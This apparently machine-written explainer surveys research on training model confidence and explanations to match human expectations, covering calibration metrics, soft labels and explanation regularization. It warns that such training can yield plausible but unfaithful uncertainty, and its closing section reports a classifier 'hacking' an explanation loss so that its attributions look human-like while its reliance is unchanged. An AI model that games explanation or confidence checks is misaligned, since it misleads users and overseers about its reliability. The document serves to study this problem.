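# Training model confidence to match human expectations, and the risk of plausible but unfaithful uncertainty

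## What it means for stated confidence to be plausible, calibrated or faithful

Most large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will give some indication of how sure they are of an answer, either as a number ("90% confident") or as a phrase ("I think so, but I'm not certain"). This is the model's stated confidence, which research papers often call verbalized confidence. People rely on it to decide whether to act on an answer, look it up or ask someone else. Stated confidence is text like the rest of a model's output, so developers can train it in the same way, by giving the model examples to copy or by rewarding the statements they prefer. They then have to choose what the statements should match. They could use people's judgments and behaviour, such as how hard people find a question, where they hesitate and which hedges they approve of. They could also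 use the record of which answers turned out correct, or the model's own behaviour when it answers the same question many times.

Developers can use a human signal to train a model to sound unsure where people expect doubt. The model's stated doubt would then match its own mistakes if it failed on the same questions that people find hard, but nothing in the training checks for that. A model could learn to hedge about an obscure treaty and to be firm about the number of mugs in a photograph, as most sensible people would, even if it gets the treaty right and miscounts the mugs.

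### Plausibility and faithfulness

The terms "plausible" and "faithful" come from earlier research on explanations, which faced a similar problem. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) separates two properties that other researchers often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. An explanation can have either property without the other. In one of the paper's examples, a component learns from human-written explanations how to explain another model's decisions. Its explanations will tend to sound right because it learned to sound like the people who wrote them, but there is no guarantee that they reflect anything the other model computed.

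Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and believes that the explanation shows how the model reasoned. The explanation might cite earlier convictions when the prediction actually depended on the defendant's address (this detail is invented). A garbled explanation would make the judge suspicious. Because the explanation's faithfulness has legal consequences, Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a plausible but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

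Asking people to rate explanations cannot establish faithfulness. Raters who understood the model well enough to judge faithfulness would not need the explanation, so their ratings measure plausibility. Comparing explanations with human-written labels has the same problem, so training penalties that push a model's apparent reasons towards human ones need a separate test of faithfulness. Even proof that an explanation helps its users would not establish that it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would come to trust the sensible-looking highlights and do better at their task, although the highlights never show what drove a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be measured in degrees, since every explanation simplifies and would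 fail a strict yes-or-no standard.

Language models now write explanations of their own answers. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, warned that the demand for user-friendly explanations pushes developers towards plausibility and may reduce faithfulness. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026), in *From Plausible to Actionable*, still call such explanations "highly plausible, questionably faithful", and they doubt that the standard tests can show whether an explanation is faithful. A common test deletes the words that an explanation names and checks whether the answer changes. But a language model's answer can change because a comma is missing, or stay the same because the model relies on what it learned in training. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, treats usefulness to the reader as distinct from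 both plausibility and faithfulness.

### What confidence can match

Stated confidence is plausible if it matches human expectations, calibrated if it matches how often the model is correct, and faithful if it matches the model's intrinsic uncertainty. Calibration applies because a confidence statement is a forecast, which can be checked against outcomes.

Stated confidence will seem plausible if it fits either of two kinds of human expectation: how unsure people are of the answer themselves, or how much they doubt that the model will get it right. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) studied the second kind, using 19,000 examples of how people who have seen a model succeed or fail guess where else it will succeed. The guesses followed a regular pattern, but more capable models could still do worse on the questions people chose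 to give them, especially when the stakes were high.

Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the model is correct. Calibration doesn't depend on whether people find the statement natural or on how the model arrived at it.

Intrinsic uncertainty is the uncertainty in the model itself. Researchers usually estimate it from the probabilities that the model assigns to its output, or from how much its answers disagree when it is asked the same question repeatedly. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) uses repeated answers, and scores each response by the gap between how decisive it sounds and how consistent those answers are. In practice, according to *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026), "I am confident" should mean that the model would probably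 give the same answer if asked again. Confidence that meets this standard is faithful even if the answer is false. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time and states it firmly, the firm wording accurately reflects the model's state, and the 2026 paper calls the error an "honest mistake". Confidence can also be well calibrated without being faithful. For example, it could come from a separate program that looks answers up in an encyclopedia, and so have nothing to do with the model's own state.

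Recent papers make these comparisons separately. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes "faithful calibration", the match between stated and intrinsic confidence, from calibration against facts, and *MetaFaith* (2025) uses separate measures for the two. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), by Moore, Roberts and colleagues, covers 30 small open models (1 to 13 billion parameters). It compares each model's uncertainty, read from its output probabilities, with human uncertainty and, separately, with the model's own correctness. On one set of general-knowledge questions, many models' uncertainty weakly or moderately resembled people's when the models chose among listed options. When the models had to write their own answers, the resemblance almost vanished but calibration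 stayed good, so a model can be calibrated without having humanlike uncertainty. The study inferred people's confidence from how split or how slow their answers were, and by these measures people were mostly worse calibrated than the models. This is a reason to be careful about using human uncertainty as a training target.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) argues that people will only find a machine's uncertainty intuitive and trustworthy if it imitates human language to some degree. This need not conflict with faithfulness, because the wording of a hedge and its placement are separate choices. A model can borrow "I'm fairly sure" from people and still use the phrase only where its own answers are fairly consistent. Faithfulness is at risk when training on human examples also determines where the model hedges. The 2026 paper by Yona and colleagues describes how this could go unnoticed.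 A model might learn to hedge whenever a question mentions something rare, for example, and this could be mistaken for self-knowledge.

### How to measure the match

Stated confidence is calibrated when it matches how often the answers are correct. For example, of 100 answers given with 70% confidence, about 70 are correct. A common measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% on half of its answers, and 70% of those are correct. On the other half, its stated confidence is 50%, and 50% are correct. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, so the expected calibration error is 0.10.

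Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. The usual measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to Yona and colleagues, published values for realistic factual questions cluster between 0.70 and 0.85. In their simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 that is wrong 25% of the time would have to withhold 52% of its correct answers to reduce its error rate to 5%.

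The Brier score is the mean squared difference between stated confidence and the outcome, where a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower scores are better. A stated confidence of 0.9 gives a squared difference of 0.01 if the answer is right and 0.81 if it is wrong. Both poor calibration and poor discrimination raise the score.

Output consistency is how strongly a model's answers to one question concentrate on a single answer. If 19 of 20 sampled answers agree, output consistency is 0.95. It is a rough estimate of intrinsic uncertainty because it depends on how much randomness the sampling allows.

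### An example with four kinds of question

In this invented example, a model faces four equally common kinds of question. For each kind, the table gives the chance of success people would expect, the model's output consistency, and the share of its answers that are correct.

| Kind of question | Human expectation | Output consistency | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: looks easy, model knows the answer | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
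| B: looks easy, model reliably wrong | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 |
| C: looks hard, model knows the answer | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| D: looks hard, model guesses | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.25 |

Suppose training makes a model's stated confidence match human expectation exactly. Its stated confidence is then 0.95 on A and B, where its accuracy is (0.95 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.525, and 0.30 on C and D, where its accuracy is (0.95 + 0.25) / 2 = 0.60. The model is therefore more confident on the pair where it is less accurate. A user who trusted the confident answers and checked the doubtful ones would be checking the more accurate half, and would still find every confidence statement reasonable.

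If stated confidence copies output consistency instead, it is faithful by construction. Stated confidence is then 0.30 on D, where the model is right a quarter of the time, and 0.95 on everything else, where it is right two thirds of the time. This identifies the guesses, but it doesn't separate B from A and C, because output consistency is the same whether the model repeats a wrong answer or a right one.

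A model could also state a confidence of 0.5625 on every question. This would be perfectly calibrated, because 0.5625 is its average accuracy over the four kinds, but it wouldn't help the user judge which answers are more likely to be right. Yona and colleagues make the same point with a constant 0.6.

| Rule for stated confidence | Expected calibration error | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
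| Copy human expectation | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| Copy output consistency | 0.23 | 0.66 | 0.27 |
| Always say 0.5625 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Say the actual accuracy of each kind | 0 | 0.91 | 0.09 |

The empty constant gets a better Brier score than the faithful rule. About three quarters of the faithful rule's Brier score comes from kind B, where the stated confidence is 0.95 but nine in ten answers are wrong. Judging by AUROC alone would instead favor output consistency. Copied human expectation differs from output consistency only on kind C, so a faithfulness test with few kind C questions could pass a model that had learned nothing about itself.

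How much of this carries over to real models depends on the mix of questions, which the example sets arbitrarily. If C and D are equally common, the ranking reverses only when B makes up more than about 41% of the questions that look easy. If C outnumbers D by seven to three, that threshold drops to about 25%. Below these thresholds, confidence that copies human expectation ranks the two groups in the right order and may be of some use, but it still assigns 0.95 to every error of kind B.

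### How common these questions are in practice

Kind C is common, at least on exams. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 21 models questions from four tests, with each question's difficulty known from students' results. The correlation between difficulty for students and difficulty for models ranged from 0.13 on a medical licensing exam to 0.39 on SAT mathematics. Of the third of medical questions that were hardest for students, 70% were each solved by more than 90% of the models. Kind B looked rare by comparison. Of the third of questions that were easiest for students, between 0% and 1.3%, depending on the test, were answered wrongly by most models.

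*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases of kind B. Its benchmark consists of questions that are easy for people, such as counting objects in a picture, but that at least one model had answered incorrectly. Among its seed questions, the 18 models tested got 89% right where all four human raters had succeeded and 93% where only three had, so agreement among the raters did not indicate where models would do well. Across question categories, models tended to do better where people did worse (a rank correlation of −0.64). People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always solved. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest tasks for people and among the hardest for the models. Some of the errors fit kind B closely. For example, when given a famous riddle with one condition changed, a model would recite the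 textbook answer. These results are weak evidence of how often such errors occur, because the questions were chosen for having caused model failures. Even on these questions, the five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try.

Other evidence is mixed. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) reports that error rates across a population of models reflect part of what people judge to be difficult, though imperfectly. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of automatic grading of short answers, found no reliable link between how well human graders agreed on an item and how well language models graded it. Human graders probably disagree because marking rules are vague, while models probably make errors because of children's spelling and the way software splits text into tokens. None of the studies supports a single number, across all tasks, for how closely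 human difficulty matches model difficulty.

Li and colleagues' figures probably understate kind B for any one model, because they count only questions that most models fail. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) studied self-consistent errors, in which a model's main answer is wrong and 15 further samples all agree with it. These errors tend to be specific to one model. A larger model from another family consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Within the two model families the paper tracked, self-consistent errors held steady or rose slightly as models grew, while errors that varied between samples became much rarer.

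Tan and colleagues also tested how well semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning and measures how spread out they are, catches these errors. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied between samples, but between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors, which is about chance or worse. The faithful rule in the example misses self-consistent errors for the same reason. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* limits its aim to arbitrary errors and sets apart cases where a model is consistently wrong, for instance because its training data contained a common misconception. Models can also be confidently wrong when they have the relevant knowledge. *HACK* (2025) found that 9% to 43% of false answers from such models came with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure.

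Hedges that miss such errors may make people more likely to accept them. In an experiment reported in *Referential Uncertainty in Human--AI Collaboration* (2026), hedging all the incorrect turns and no others cut people's acceptance of those turns from 59% to 34%, while acceptance of the correct turns hardly changed. When the hedges instead followed the model's own uncertainty, acceptance of the errors they missed rose from 56% to 62%. The six-point rise could be noise, but it is consistent with people assuming that an unhedged answer is safe once they have seen the model hedge.

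## Training on human uncertainty labels

One way to make a model's confidence resemble people's is to put their uncertainty into the training labels. If 38 of 51 people saw a cat in a photograph and 13 saw a dog, a developer can train the model on that split and not just on the label "cat". Researchers have mostly tried this on classifiers, which assign a probability to each class in a fixed list. A classifier's confidence is the probability it assigns to its top class, not a statement like "I'm fairly sure". As with stated confidence, though, this probability may not reflect how likely the model is to be wrong, because the labels record where people are unsure and the model may make mistakes on different examples.

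### How votes become soft labels

Suppose 100 people judge how one sentence relates to another, and 62 think the second follows from the first (entailment), 25 think it may or may not be true (neutral), and 13 think it conflicts with the first (contradiction). Developers usually train the model on "entailment" and discard the other judgments. A soft label instead uses the proportions (0.62, 0.25, 0.13) as the training target.

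The training loss is cross-entropy. For human proportions p and model probabilities q over the classes k, it is

H(p, q) = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

With a single label, the loss reduces to −log q for "entailment", which keeps falling as that probability approaches 1. With the soft label, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human proportions. In *Distributions In, Distributions Out*, Singh, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) write the loss as H(p) + KL(p‖q). H(p) is the entropy of the votes, which measures how spread out they are, and the KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities are from the vote proportions. Training can't change the votes, so it can lower the loss only by bringing the model's probabilities closer to those proportions.

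The best-known early experiment is by Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. They collected 511,400 human judgments on 10,000 small photographs, about 51 per image, in the CIFAR-10H dataset. They then trained eight kinds of image network on these judgments, and the same eight on single labels. On other photographs from the same collection, average accuracy was 84.5% with the judgments and 83.5% with single labels. On images chosen to be unfamiliar, such as an ibex labelled as a deer, it was 51.4% with the judgments and 49.4% with single labels. The networks trained on the judgments were also far less confident when wrong, and only slightly less confident when right.

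Collecting fifty votes per image is expensive. *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator* (2022) instead asked six annotators per image for probabilities. But people are often bad at estimating probabilities, and *Learning with Confidence* (2024) treats their over- and underconfidence as a kind of label noise. *Don't Waste a Single Annotation* (2023) adjusts each annotator's confidence score according to how often others agreed when that annotator gave the same score. The adjusted score should better predict what other annotators will say, which may not be correct.

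In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) showed 480 people images of handwritten digits and asked them to mark each of the ten possible digits "yes", "no" or "unsure" rather than give numerical estimates. Each image had about six annotators. In one version of the labels, "unsure" counts half as much as "yes". If one annotator marks 1 as "yes" and 7 as "unsure", the weights of 1 and 0.5 become probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. If another marks 7 as "yes" and every other digit as "no", the average of the two is 0.33 for 1 and 0.67 for 7.

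The number of annotators needed depends on what the model should learn. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (Kohli, 2026) used ChaosNLI, a set of 3,113 sentence pairs with 100 judgments each. Training on three judgments per pair achieved 81% of the possible reduction in KL divergence, but only 51% of the possible gain in identifying which pairs people disagree about. With 20 judgments, the figures were 94% and 89%. A few judgments are often enough to find the most common answer, but not to estimate how large the minority is.

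Split votes also don't always mean that annotators were unsure. For *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Riedler, Orth and colleagues, 2026), five people labeled each of 225 sentence pairs and rated their own confidence from 1 to 6. Average confidence was 5.39 when all five agreed and still 4.67 when they split three to two. Many split votes therefore come from people who are fairly sure of opposite answers. A model trained on those votes learns to express uncertainty about questions that hardly any individual annotator found uncertain.

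### What a model learns from a human target

The effect of a human target can be worked out exactly. Let h be the confidence that a person expresses about question x, and let c(x) be the model's confidence after training. Suppose training minimizes the mean squared difference between them, E[(c − h)²]. For any one question,

E[(c − h)² | x] = (c − E[h | x])² + Var(h | x)

The variance is the spread of people's judgments, which the model's confidence can't affect. The loss is therefore lowest when c(x) = E[h | x], the average human judgment on that question. Cross-entropy gives the same result. This calculation doesn't use the model's own answer, so the target is the same whether that answer is right or wrong.

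Now suppose a researcher scores this confidence against correctness. Let a(x) be the model's accuracy on question x, meaning the probability that its answer is right. The expected Brier score is

E[(c − a)²] + E[a(1 − a)]

The second term remains even when confidence equals accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time and states 0.7 still scores 0.21, since each outcome is 0 or 1. The first term is the penalty for stating any other confidence. For a model that has learned its human target perfectly, it is the mean squared gap between human expectation and the model's accuracy. Human targets therefore help only to the extent that the difficulty people expect matches the model's accuracy. More annotators or longer training can bring the model closer to the human average, but if that average differs from the model's accuracy, the gap remains.

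The table shows the first term, (c − a)², for the four kinds of question in the earlier example, under three rules for stated confidence.

| Kind of question | Copy human expectation | Copy output consistency | Always say 0.5625 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: looks easy, model knows the answer | 0 | 0 | 0.150 |
| B: looks easy, model reliably wrong | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0.214 |
| C: looks hard, model knows the answer | 0.423 | 0 | 0.150 |
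| D: looks hard, model guesses | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.098 |
| Average | 0.287 | 0.181 | 0.153 |
| Brier score, after adding E[a(1 − a)] = 0.093 | 0.380 | 0.274 | 0.246 |

Matching human expectations adds no loss on kind A and almost none on kind D, where people happen to be right about the model. About 63% of the added loss comes from kind B and nearly all the rest from kind C.

Some agreement between human expectation and accuracy isn't enough to make a human target useful. Writing h̄ for the average human judgment on each question, and expanding the square, human-matched confidence beats a constant equal to the model's average accuracy only if

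2 Cov(h̄, a) > Var(h̄) + (E[h̄] − E[a])²

With the spreads in the example, this requires a correlation of about 0.43 between human expectation and accuracy, but the example's correlation is −0.10. Li and colleagues' exam correlations, 0.13 to 0.39, would also be too low at these spreads, although real spreads will differ.

A developer who knows which of the model's answers were correct can lower this bar by fitting a straight line from human confidence to accuracy. The first term then becomes Var(a)(1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation, so any correlation helps a little. A correlation of 0.39 would remove about 15% of the constant's extra loss. But this method trains on correctness as well as human labels.

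The calculation holds the model's answers fixed. In a classifier, soft labels can also change which class gets the highest probability, so they may raise accuracy as well as change confidence.

### How closely models match people before training

Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) expected image networks to be uncertain about the same pictures as people. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, they measured human and network uncertainty by entropy and compared six ways of estimating the network's. The highest correlation between the two was 0.24 on CIFAR-10H and 0.35 on ImageNet-16H, a set of photographs with added noise. There was essentially no correlation on CIFAR-N, another set with several human labels per image.

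Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested eight networks on CIFAR-10H and on FER+, a set of faces labeled by expression. Model uncertainty had a correlation with human disagreement of 0.24 to 0.35 on CIFAR-10H and 0.41 to 0.55 on FER+. Newer models that handle both text and images don't obviously do better. Riedler and colleagues' 13 models had a median correlation with human uncertainty of 0.235 on sentence pairs and 0.147 when an image replaced the first sentence.

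Singh and Pakrashi regard this mismatch as dangerous. On 5,044 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10H images, the annotators disagreed but all eight networks gave the same answer. They call these "a critical failure case", because people would want an expert to look at the image, while the models simply classify it. But the networks' shared answer was wrong on only 8 of the 5,044. Many of these images were probably not very ambiguous, since a single dissenter among about 51 annotators is enough to put an image in this group, but the networks' agreement was still justified. These are questions of kind C, and making the networks as doubtful as people would have made their confidence less accurate.

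The results on faces show how much information a model's own uncertainty can add. Among faces that people disagreed about, the networks' majority answer was wrong on 103 of 1,195 (9%) when the networks all agreed, and on 497 of 1,376 (36%) when they didn't. Human disagreement alone can't separate these two groups, so a model trained to reproduce only that disagreement could lose some of the information that does separate them.

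### What soft labels change

Training on soft labels brings a model's uncertainty closer to people's. The table gives the correlation between the entropy of the model's probabilities and the entropy of human votes.

| Study | Data | Single labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mendes and colleagues | CIFAR-10H | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Mendes and colleagues | ImageNet-16H | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| Singh and colleagues | CIFAR-10H, ambiguous subset | 0.353 | 0.493 |
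| Singh and colleagues | ChaosNLI | 0.130 | 0.284 |
| Kohli | ChaosNLI | 0.487 | 0.643 |

The two ChaosNLI results differ mainly in their starting point. Singh and colleagues trained a small classifier on top of a fixed text representation, while Kohli trained a whole language model that had already learned the task from other data. Both gains are about 0.15.

Softening the labels without human votes didn't produce the same improvement. Kohli tested this with label smoothing, which takes some probability from the chosen class and spreads it evenly over all the classes. At a strength of 0.3, every "entailment" label becomes (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), whether or not people found the pair ambiguous. At five strengths, the correlation stayed between 0.446 and 0.489, about the same as with single labels. So the model needs human votes to learn which pairs people disagree about. The advantage of labels based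 on human votes also remained when Kohli built them from 80 annotators and tested against the other 20 (0.577, against 0.425 for single labels), so the model hadn't just learned the quirks of particular annotators.

Pavlovic and colleagues addressed a different confound. Collecting new votes can correct a wrong label, so a model trained on soft labels may improve only because its labels are more accurate. They trained a control on the new majority label, without the vote proportions. On ordinary digits that annotators disagreed about, the corrected labels changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +1.7 percentage points, depending on the network, and the proportions added another 0.9 to 4.9 points. On a second set, of deliberately ambiguous computer-generated digits, people's majority answer differed from the original label on about a third of the images, so correcting the labels had a large effect,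 adding 9 to 15 points on the digits that annotators agreed about. The proportions added another 4 to 7 points.

None of this shows that the model's confidence better predicts its own errors. Mendes and colleagues say in their abstract that soft labels improve calibration, but their results show only higher correlations with human judgments. Those correlations mean that the training worked as intended and that what the model learned carries over to new examples.

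### When human votes also define the right answer

On the sentence pair that people split 62, 25 and 13, a model that had learned the split perfectly would answer "entailment" with confidence 0.62. Whether this confidence is calibrated depends on what counts as correct. If the right answer is whatever a randomly chosen annotator would say, the model is right 62% of the time and is perfectly calibrated. If the right answer is the majority vote, the model is always right on pairs like this one, and its confidence is too low. If the right answer is a fact that doesn't depend on the annotators, we can't tell from the vote alone how often the model is right.

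Kohli's results show the difference between the first two standards. Soft labels reduced the KL divergence from human votes from 0.226 to 0.136, but expected calibration error against majority labels rose from 0.036 to 0.098, while accuracy hardly changed. Kohli argues that the majority standard is wrong here because, under it, a model that reports a real split counts as underconfident. That is reasonable if the aim is to predict the split, but then the model matches people partly by construction, because the votes are both the training target and the test.

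Pavlovic and colleagues' ambiguous digits are an example of this. The original labels for these images came from a model. On digits that people disagreed about, a network trained on the original labels scored 88% against those labels, while one trained on human soft labels scored 59%. Against people's majority answers, the first network scored 56% and the second 65%. Each network outscored the other on the kind of label it was trained on. No one wrote these digits, so no writer's intention can settle which labels are right.

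Singh and colleagues argue that when annotators legitimately disagree, the distribution of their votes is the right target and "not a noisy estimate of it". This is convincing for their dataset of politeness ratings. Politeness depends on how people take a message, so a model that predicts a 60–40 split has learned something true about the question. The argument is less convincing for their photographs. A blurry animal is either a cat or a dog, even if people can't tell which. Their disagreement is evidence of how hard the picture is for people, and it may be easier or harder for a model.

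### Tests against an independent answer

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, provides a better test. Each label is the digit the writer was asked to write, so a digit can be labeled 7 even if most readers see a 1. Pavlovic and colleagues scored their networks against both these original labels and the annotators' new votes. The table gives the Brier scores on digits that the annotators disagreed about. These scores cover all the classes at once, so they aren't comparable with those in the four-question example.

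| Training labels | Small network | Deeper network | LeNet (an image network) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 0.613 | 0.610 | 0.425 |
| New majority labels | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.454 |
| Human soft labels, "unsure" counted as half | 0.577 | 0.554 | 0.370 |

Human soft labels gave the best results in all three networks, measured against a standard the annotators had no part in setting. This is the strongest evidence here that human uncertainty can improve a model's confidence about its own answers. It also fits the derivation, because many of the same digits were hard for both people and networks. LeNet trained on the original labels got 94% right where annotators agreed and 72% where they didn't, so human doubt was a useful guide to where the network would fail.

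Part of the benefit may come from regularization, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely. A network trained only on single labels can keep lowering its training loss by becoming more certain, even about an unreadable scrawl. With soft labels, the loss rises if the network becomes more certain than the label. In Singh and colleagues' experiments, performance on held-out data began to worsen earlier with single labels than with soft ones. Pavlovic and colleagues also found that training on soft labels made confidence more consistent across training runs, especially for disputed digits. Models are often overconfident on hard items, and people's votes can reduce this overconfidence even if they only roughly reflect the model's weaknesses.

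But softer labels can reduce overconfidence without any information about particular examples. On ChaosNLI, label smoothing at a strength of 0.3 improved the Brier score against human votes by about 60% as much as human soft labels did. Kohli split that score into calibration error and resolution, which measures how well the model's probabilities separate examples with different votes. Smoothing cut calibration error from 0.033 to 0.012 but left resolution almost unchanged, moving it from 0.160 to 0.161. Human labels cut the error to 0.005 and raised resolution to 0.171. Pavlovic and colleagues didn't include a label-smoothing control, so it's unclear how much of their gain on MNIST came from information about which digits people found hard.

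In a more revealing control, Peterson and colleagues took networks already trained on ordinary CIFAR-10 labels and trained them further on different kinds of target. One kind gave every cat picture the same soft label, the average of people's votes on all the cat pictures, and did the same for the other classes. These averages reflect that people sometimes mistake cats for dogs, but not which cats they mistake. The table gives the cross-entropy for two of the networks, where lower is better. The new photographs come from CIFAR-10.1, a later collection made to resemble CIFAR-10.

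| Network and further training | Human votes | Original CIFAR-10 labels | New photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, single labels | 0.59 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| DenseNet, category averages | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| DenseNet, votes on each image | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.40 |
| PyramidNet, single labels | 0.51 | 0.11 | 0.38 |
| PyramidNet, category averages | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.32 |
| PyramidNet, votes on each image | 0.28 | 0.13 | 0.35 |

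Training on the votes for each image was clearly the best way to predict human votes. Against the original labels, both kinds of soft target did slightly worse than single labels, probably because the networks already got most of these images right and the extra doubt was unnecessary. Soft targets helped on the new photographs, where the networks did worse, but category averages did nearly as well as per-image votes in DenseNet and better in PyramidNet. Peterson and colleagues attribute the benefits of their soft labels to human uncertainty about individual images. The table supports this for predicting human votes, but for predicting the right label on new photographs, these two networks got most of the gain from category averages, which don't show which images people found uncertain.

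## Training a model's explanations to match human rationales

Annotators can record why they chose a label as well as how sure they were. For example, someone who labels a film review as positive can also mark the words that led them to that judgment. The marked words are a human rationale. Developers use rationales to train classifiers whose apparent reasons match people's. This training may change which words the classifier relies on, or only which words its explanations highlight. Training on soft labels leaves a similar uncertainty.

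### The training objective

An attribution technique scores how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. Explanation regularization compares these scores with the human rationale during training and adds a penalty for the difference:

L(θ) = L_cls(θ) + λ L_expl(θ)

θ is the set of parameters that training adjusts. L_cls is the classification loss, the same cross-entropy as in the last section. L_expl is the explanation loss, the average of S(E(C, x), e) over the training examples. E(C, x) is the attribution for classifier C on text x, e is the human rationale, and S measures how far the attribution is from the rationale. λ is the strength of the penalty, and when it is 0 the method reduces to ordinary training. People have to mark words only in the training texts, because the finished classifier works on unmarked ones.

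In an invented example, annotators label the review "Slow start but wonderful, moving film" as positive and mark "wonderful" and "moving". The classifier, however, has learned that positive reviews in the training data happen to use the word "film" and negative ones "movie". The attribution technique here is attention, a set of weights inside the network that sum to 1, so the target also divides a total of 1 between the marked words.

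| | Slow | start | but | wonderful | moving | film |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target from the human rationale | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Attention before the training step | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Attention after the training step | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.30 |

The classifier gives the review a 0.80 probability of being "positive", so the classification loss is −ln 0.80 = 0.22. The explanation loss is the mean absolute difference between attention and the target over the six words, which is 0.23. With λ = 1, the total loss is 0.46. The training program calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect this total, then moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers it. After the step, attention on "film" has dropped from 0.40 to 0.30, and the explanation loss is 0.20.

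After many such steps, the classifier is meant to judge reviews by words like "wonderful" and stop using "film". It should then do better on new data where the old pattern doesn't hold, such as reviews from a website where everyone writes "film". But the penalty applies to the attention weights, and the classifier's decisions may depend on "film" as much as before.

The earliest work on this method cited in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions* (Ferreira, Titov and Aziz, 2024) is by Ross and colleagues (2017), who penalized gradient-based attributions. Later papers reported that explanation regularization improved classification, including on texts from outside the training domain, and credited the improvement to models relying more on the words people mark. Ferreira and colleagues point out that the evidence for that reliance came mostly from guided attributions,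 which the penalty had trained to resemble human rationales. They argue that researchers also need to check non-guided attributions, which come from techniques not used in training.

### Whether the classifier relies on the marked words

Ferreira and colleagues trained classifiers on SST-2, a set of film review snippets labeled positive or negative. They used a heuristic to derive the rationales from existing annotations, and trained each version with 15 random seeds.

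They guided the training with one of three techniques. Top-layer attention uses only the attention weights of the network's last layer. Attention rollout combines the weights of all the layers. Input-times-gradient multiplies each input by how sensitive the output is to it. They used two more techniques, ALTI and DecompX, only for testing. Both trace how information from each word passes through the whole network. The table shows how well each attribution agrees with the human rationales. The score is an AUROC multiplied by 100, so 50 means a marked word is no more likely than an unmarked one to get the higher attribution.

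| Training | Top-layer attention | Rollout | Input-times-gradient | ALTI | DecompX with classification head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rationales | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 59.0 | 58.5 |
| Penalty on top-layer attention | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 64.5 | 58.4 |
| Penalty on rollout | 37.0 | 28.7 | 50.8 | 60.2 | 58.6 |
| Penalty on input-times-gradient | 44.6 | 27.6 | 53.8 | 61.7 | 58.0 |

Guiding top-layer attention toward human rationales more than doubled its score. The scores for DecompX, rollout and input-times-gradient stayed the same, and ALTI's rose by 5.5 points, which Ferreira and colleagues regard as small. A researcher who looked only at the guided attribution would conclude that the classifier had learned to rely on the same words people do, but most of the other techniques show no such change.

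The network's structure makes this possible. The classifier is a transformer, a stack of layers that each update the representation of every word by mixing in information from other words. Attention weights set the proportions of the mix, and the top layer's weights describe only the last round of mixing, after lower layers have already moved information between words. In the example, lower layers could copy the evidence from "film" into the representation of "wonderful". The top layer could then put most of its weight on "wonderful", as the penalty requires, and still use the evidence from "film". Each layer also adds its input to its output, so a judgment formed lower down can reach the final step without depending on top-layer attention.

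The layer-by-layer results fit this account. Ferreira and colleagues scored the attributions at each layer and found that guidance had made them more like human rationales only at the top of the network. They describe the model as "hacking" the explanation loss, meaning that it lowers the loss without the intended change in what it relies on.

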